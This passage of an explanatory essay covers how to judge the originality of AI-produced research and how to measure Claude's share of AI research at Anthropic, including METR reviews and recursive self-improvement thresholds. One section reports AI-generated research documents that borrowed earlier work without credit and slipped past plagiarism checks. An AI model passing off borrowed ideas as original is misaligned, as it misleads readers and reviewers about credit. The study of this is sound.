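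Models can do much of this searching, as the Erdős problems show. It would be sensible to use a different model from the one that produced the idea, and to have a specialist check its findings, since a model may cite papers only loosely related to the idea.

A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than one that finds a match. The solution in the 1981 paper went unnoticed for more than 40 years, and people kept finding published solutions to Erdős problems after a model had apparently solved them. Researchers should report how long they searched and where, so readers can judge how much weight to give an empty result.

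A match does not prove that the model used the earlier paper, because the model may have reached the same idea independently, as Leibniz did with calculus. Either way, the new paper should credit the earlier author with having the idea first.

### Models and problems that rule out the answer

Evaluators can rule out copying more firmly if they know when the model's training data ends. A model whose data stops in 2024 cannot have copied a proof first written in 2025 unless it had internet access or someone put the proof in the prompt.

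The date has to cover private data as well as publications. In a statement about its Navier–Stokes result, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the related work of Levent Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster before the pair released it. But OpenAI could not rule out that de-identified data derived from the pair's use of its products played a role, though it considered this unlikely. Outsiders cannot check this because they cannot see the data.

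Another solution is to use problems whose answers nobody has published. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) shared ten questions from their own research. The 11 mathematicians knew the answers but kept them encrypted until 13 February 2026. Anyone could try the questions for a week.

OpenAI claimed to have solved six of the ten. In a roundup that month, Anthropic (2026), a competitor, praised the test but stressed that how the problems were solved matters a great deal. The organisers had set no rules about this and did not grade the answers, so a team could have given its model hints. Ten questions are also very few, so even if all six answers were right and the model had no help, its success rate on similar questions could be anywhere from about 30 to 80 per cent.

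The second batch was stricter. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes a formal benchmark that tested four systems on ten new problems. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the others were harnesses (programs that call publicly available models) from academic teams at ETH Zurich and Aarhus, UCLA and Princeton. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) reports that the organisers ran the test under controlled conditions and that experts refereed the solutions for correctness and exposition.

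First Proof protects well against copying a complete answer. It cannot rule out a situation like the co-scientist case, where most parts of the unpublished answer were already available. The organisers also supply the statement to prove, and a surprising true statement may itself be the key idea. A high score would therefore show that a system can find proofs it hasn't seen, but not that it can decide what is worth proving. Each batch of problems can be used only once, because later models may train on the published solutions.

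*Mathematics in the age of AI* treats First Proof as evidence about capability, but ten problems chosen by their authors may not resemble mathematics in general. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instead draws a random sample from a collection of open conjectures that mathematicians had stated in their papers. The two tests complement each other. Random sampling prevents companies from reporting only their successes, but it protects less against retrieval than First Proof does, because a conjecture in the collection may have a forgotten solution, as the Erdős problems did.

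### Asking experts what is new

Someone still has to judge how far an idea goes beyond what people already knew. Experts often judge novelty by whether they have seen the idea before, which works badly if the original is obscure. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead asked 13 experts to assume that AI-generated research documents might have sources and to look for them.

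The experts judged that 12 of the 50 documents they examined (24 per cent) either paraphrased earlier work, with each part of the method matching a part of the original, or borrowed significantly from it. None of the 12 acknowledged the original, and they got past the plagiarism checks built into the systems that produced them. In separate experiments, Gupta and Pruthi had a language model plagiarise ideas and found that automated detectors were not good at catching the plagiarism.

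Experts judged 12 of the 50 documents to be "significantly borrowed", which is good evidence that the problem is common, but the sample is too small to give a precise rate. Sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 14 to 37 per cent. The experts may also have missed some sources, so the other 38 documents were not necessarily original. But "significantly borrowed" is a matter of judgment, and experts looking for similarities may be quicker to see them. Researchers would have to search just as hard for the sources of human work before concluding that models borrow more than people do.

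The study also dates from early 2025, so the rate for current models could be very different. The method is still useful. For example, it could be used to check whether the research proposals that Chen and colleagues collected contained more borrowed ideas when they were written with AI.

In mathematics, an expert can look for the one step on which a proof depends. Henry Yuen did this for an OpenAI proof in his own field in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*. Two players who cannot communicate but may share entangled particles play n copies of a game at once. The problem is how quickly their chance of winning every copy falls as n grows, if they cannot be sure of winning a single copy. In 2016 Yuen proved that it falls at least as fast as an inverse power of n, but left open whether it falls exponentially. For example, with 100 copies, a chance of 1/n is 1 in 100, while a chance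 of 0.9ⁿ is about 1 in 38,000.

OpenAI's model proved the exponential version. Yuen presumed the proof was correct, identified what he took to be its crux, and asked whether other experts found it familiar. He had tried GPT-5.5 on the same problem a month earlier and made little progress, which is some evidence that the answer was not readily available in the literature.

His approach is good because it focuses on the key idea and invites people who have read different things to correct him. A more systematic version would give several experts the new proof and the closest known results, and ask each to mark the steps that a competent specialist who knew those results would not have thought of. If they mark the same step, that step is probably the new idea, but if they disagree, the paper should not be cited as clear evidence of originality.

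### Why a strict standard undercredits the model

One objection to all these checks is that people also build their discoveries out of earlier work. If a model should get no credit for an idea whose parts were already in print, most scientists should get none either. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons she was not surprised that an AI could create new knowledge by combining existing information, though she regarded Google's study as more of a showcase.

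The co-scientist case shows how easily the rule becomes unfair. Critics pointed out that the system had started from the 2023 paper and needed only one more step, but Penadés's group had started from the same paper. If the system only recombined known ideas, so did the researchers when they formed their hypothesis. The researchers also showed by experiment that the hypothesis was true, and the co-scientist did nothing comparable.

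US patent law lets human inventors take ideas from other sources, as in the Morse case. An evaluator who accepts that should not deny a model credit just because it drew on papers.

One way to judge a step's originality is to ask who else had the same material and failed to take it. Mathematicians had decades to improve on the grid in the unit distance problem, and none did, so that step was probably difficult. Few people were working on cf-PICIs, and only about two years passed between the group's paper and the co-scientist's answer, so others' failure to take that step is weaker evidence of originality. The test can mislead when a problem has attracted little interest. Some Erdős problems may have stayed open because hardly anyone tried them.

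The sources and the model can both get credit. Mathematicians routinely cite the theorems they use and still get credit for what they prove with them. If OpenAI added the missing references to its Yang–Mills proof, readers could see which ideas came from earlier work, and the model would keep the credit for the rest.

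## Estimating a model's share of AI research

AI companies use their current models to help build the next ones. If models did most of this work, AI could improve faster than people can check that it is safe. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. A model's share of AI research therefore matters for safety as well as for credit.

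Anthropic has published several estimates of Claude's share. They range from 26 to over 90 per cent, mostly because they count different things.

### Who wrote the code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company launched Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and edit code on its own. In October, according to Infobae, a securities filing put Claude's share of code contributions in September at over 90 per cent.

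The apparent rise of ten points in four months may reflect different definitions. According to a footnote to the June figure, Anthropic's leaders had already estimated 90 per cent or more, counting scripts and experimental code. The 80 per cent covers only lines merged to production.

Anthropic's figure of over 80 per cent probably understates Claude's share of the code. Anthropic says that its records miss some of Claude's lines, and that the lines not credited to Claude include code generated automatically by other software. It also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If a fifth of that code did not come from Claude, engineers would be writing 1.6 times as much themselves as in 2024, which is unlikely because they spend much of their time directing and reviewing Claude.

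But who wrote the code is weak evidence of who chose the experiment. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model learns better if it sees easy examples first, and asks Claude to test this. Claude writes 2,000 lines and gets all the credit for the code, although the researcher supplied the key idea in one sentence. Claude would get no credit if it had suggested the experiment and the researcher had written the code.

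Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The analysis is not specific to AI research, where the balance may be different.

A high share of code also doesn't mean that most of the useful work would disappear without Claude. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. Some of the extra code is clearly valuable, though. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years.

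### From more code to faster research

How much eight times as much code speeds up research depends on how far extra code can make up for a shortage of other inputs. In one common economic model, research output rises by a factor of 8 to the power a, where a is the share of working time previously spent coding. Output doubles if coding took a third of the time and rises by a factor of about 1.7 if it took a quarter.

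Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, argues in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026) that standard assumptions imply a more than twofold gain for individual researchers. He notes that others at METR disagree. One reader discussed the opposite extreme, in which research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. If coding used to take half the time, even instant coding could then only double code output, unless some of the code went to waste. An eightfold rise in code output therefore means that either the proportions are not fixed or much of the code adds little to the research.

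Asking staff avoids this problem, but their estimates may be unreliable. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

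Experiments are more reliable, but they have become harder to run. In METR's trial from early 2025, software developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026) thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, but its later data were only very weak evidence of how much. It had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part. It also couldn't reliably measure how long developers spent on each task when they ran several AI agents at once.

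Even when a productivity figure is accurate, people can disagree about how much it speeds up overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would require a productivity gain about ten times larger than the fourfold gain it observed, or roughly 40-fold. The Redwood author guesses that about fivefold would be enough, at least if the gain means that everyone works that much faster.

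### Choosing the next step

Anthropic's next-step test comes closer to measuring who has the ideas. The company took real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude Code on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it picked a moment when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It showed several Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

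There were 129 such moments. Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, "beat the human choice 51% of the time", and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude "matched" the human's judgment at these rates, a weaker claim. Each percentage has a sampling error of about 8 points either way, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

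Evaluating a model only at moments when the researcher chose badly strongly favours the model. Suppose the researcher and the model are equally good, and each independently chooses well 80 per cent of the time. The model will have the better suggestion at 80 per cent of the selected moments. At all the other moments, it can at best equal the researcher.

Anthropic acknowledges that this is not a like-for-like comparison and uses the human choices mainly as a baseline for comparing models. It also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

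Combining the two results requires knowing how often researchers go wrong. If they go wrong at one decision in ten, and the model's suggestion is better 64 per cent of the time at those decisions and 20 per cent of the time at the others, then it is better about 24 per cent of the time overall. It would be better half the time only if researchers went wrong at more than two thirds of their decisions.

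The judge's hindsight matters too. At the 129 moments, it knew that the researcher's step had led to a detour, but nobody had tried the model's step, so any problems with it remained hidden. At the 127 moments, hindsight probably helped the researcher. The model's low score there shows that the judge didn't prefer whatever Claude wrote, although it could still have had a milder bias.

Neither side worked alone. The researchers were using Claude, so Claude may have suggested some of the detours that the test attributes to them. The models could read everything the researcher had done up to that point, including the choice of problem. Rerunning the sessions without the researcher's earlier hints would show how much the models depended on them.

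### The share of work that Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) addresses the broader question of how much AI research and development is done by AI. The company estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of this work at Anthropic in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. News reports such as KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* rounded this to a quarter.

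Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the estimate, using a scale based on *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI wanted to track the automation of AI research directly, because forecasters rely heavily on things that are easy to measure. It divided the work of a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Epoch AI describes the list as a first attempt and invites people to report tasks it has missed or misdescribed.

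The share of work that a model leads can rise much faster than the ratings used to calculate it. Suppose there are 100 tasks, and Claude counts as leading any task rated 4 or higher. In February every task is rated 3. By August, 26 tasks are rated 4 and the rest are still rated 3. The average rating has risen only from 3 to 3.26, but the share that Claude leads has risen from zero to 26 per cent.

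The result also depends on how the tasks are weighted. Deciding what a team should work on may take one meeting, while running the experiments takes months. If tasks are weighted by time, a model could lead almost all the work without making the most important decision.

In an experiment published in April 2026, Anthropic had Claude agents research whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, though the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The agents' share of the research is hard to estimate because they designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the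 scoring rules, without which the agents would have had nothing to optimise.

A measure of leadership can also understate Claude's contribution. If a researcher directs a project and Claude does nearly all the rest, Claude leads none of the project, no matter how much it speeds up the work.

The Claude models used as raters may also be biased, since GPT-4.1 rated AI-assisted research proposals more generously than human reviewers did. The rise would still be informative if the raters' bias stayed the same from February to August, but if Anthropic changed the rating model in between, that change could account for part of the rise.

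### Whether research was moving twice as fast

The measures give very different impressions of how close AI research is to running itself:

| Measure | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lines merged to production that Claude wrote | May 2026 | Over 80% |
| Code contributions that Claude wrote | September 2026 | Over 90% |
| Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times |
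| Researchers' own estimate of their output, compared with no AI | March 2026 | 4 times |
| Claude's next step better, where the researcher took a detour | April 2026 | 64% |
| Research and development that Claude led | August 2026 | 26% |
| Speed of research, compared with no AI | August 2026 | Less than 2 times |

The last row comes from Anthropic's August risk report. According to Benzinga's summary, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude wrote a "large majority" of the merged code and made research significantly faster, but Anthropic did not yet believe research was twice as fast as it would have been without AI.

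These results can all be true. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). At Anthropic, for example, people now have trouble reviewing code as quickly as Claude writes it. But Claude also helps with work it does not lead. If the other 74 per cent also went 1.5 times as fast, research would go about twice as fast overall.

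The exact speed matters because Anthropic's models may have crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. The private version gave a central estimate of just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

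METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models were low as of 15 July. But METR thinks these models may already have crossed the threshold.

METR also made its own estimate, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. They started from the results, using an index of successive models' capabilities. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

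Faster progress can also come from more computing power or more staff, so METR had to estimate AI's part. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but called this judgment very uncertain. If AI caused 80 per cent of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. The same calculation across the confidence interval gives 1.4 to 2.4, so AI alone may or may not have doubled the pace.

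The split is also partly arbitrary, because more computing power lets AI agents run more experiments. Estimates depend on the baseline too. METR compared recent progress with an earlier period in which researchers already had some help from AI, while Anthropic's August statement compared the pace of research with what it would be without AI.

### What the two errors would cost

Overcrediting the model can make forecasters expect AI to lead most research too early. If raters judge that the model led 1 per cent of the work in February and 26 per cent in August, an S-shaped (logistic) curve through those points reaches 90 per cent in early 2027. If the raters were too generous in August and the true share was 13 per cent, the curve doesn't reach 90 per cent until about May. Companies and governments might also work on the wrong problem, for instance by preparing for models that choose their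 own research while people still make those choices.

Such forecasts already influence the debate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from METR's assessment that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he accepts that the estimates could be wrong.

Undercrediting the model can hide that it has passed a threshold. *When AI builds itself* argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that entirely new ideas arrive years apart. If so, a model that supplies few key ideas could still double the pace. A company could miss this if it assumed that AI can't be driving progress while people still choose the experiments. In its review of the February report, METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking a similar possibility, that AI could greatly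 accelerate research before fully automating it.

Near a threshold, undercrediting the model is probably more dangerous than overcrediting it, because people may apply extra safeguards too late. A threshold based on the overall speed of research is also safer than one based on who has the ideas, because faster progress leaves less time for safety work regardless of who had them.

### The company's interest in the figures

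Anthropic has reasons to prefer both high and low numbers. Fortune (2026) notes that the June figures appeared when the company was worth almost $1 trillion, preparing to go public, and urging an industrywide pause in AI development. A high share of code advertises Claude to customers and investors, and it supports the argument that the world needs a way to slow down. But an estimate below a safety threshold makes it easier to keep developing and releasing models.

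Outsiders have few other figures to rely on. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor measures like these. After a visit of this kind, METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. Readers therefore cannot check how METR arrived at 80 per cent.

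A safety limit can also be set without determining who contributed what. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies agree on limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss is essentially a model's average surprisal per token after the first stage of training. In response, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, does not affect pretraining loss, so a model could become much better at AI research without its loss changing.
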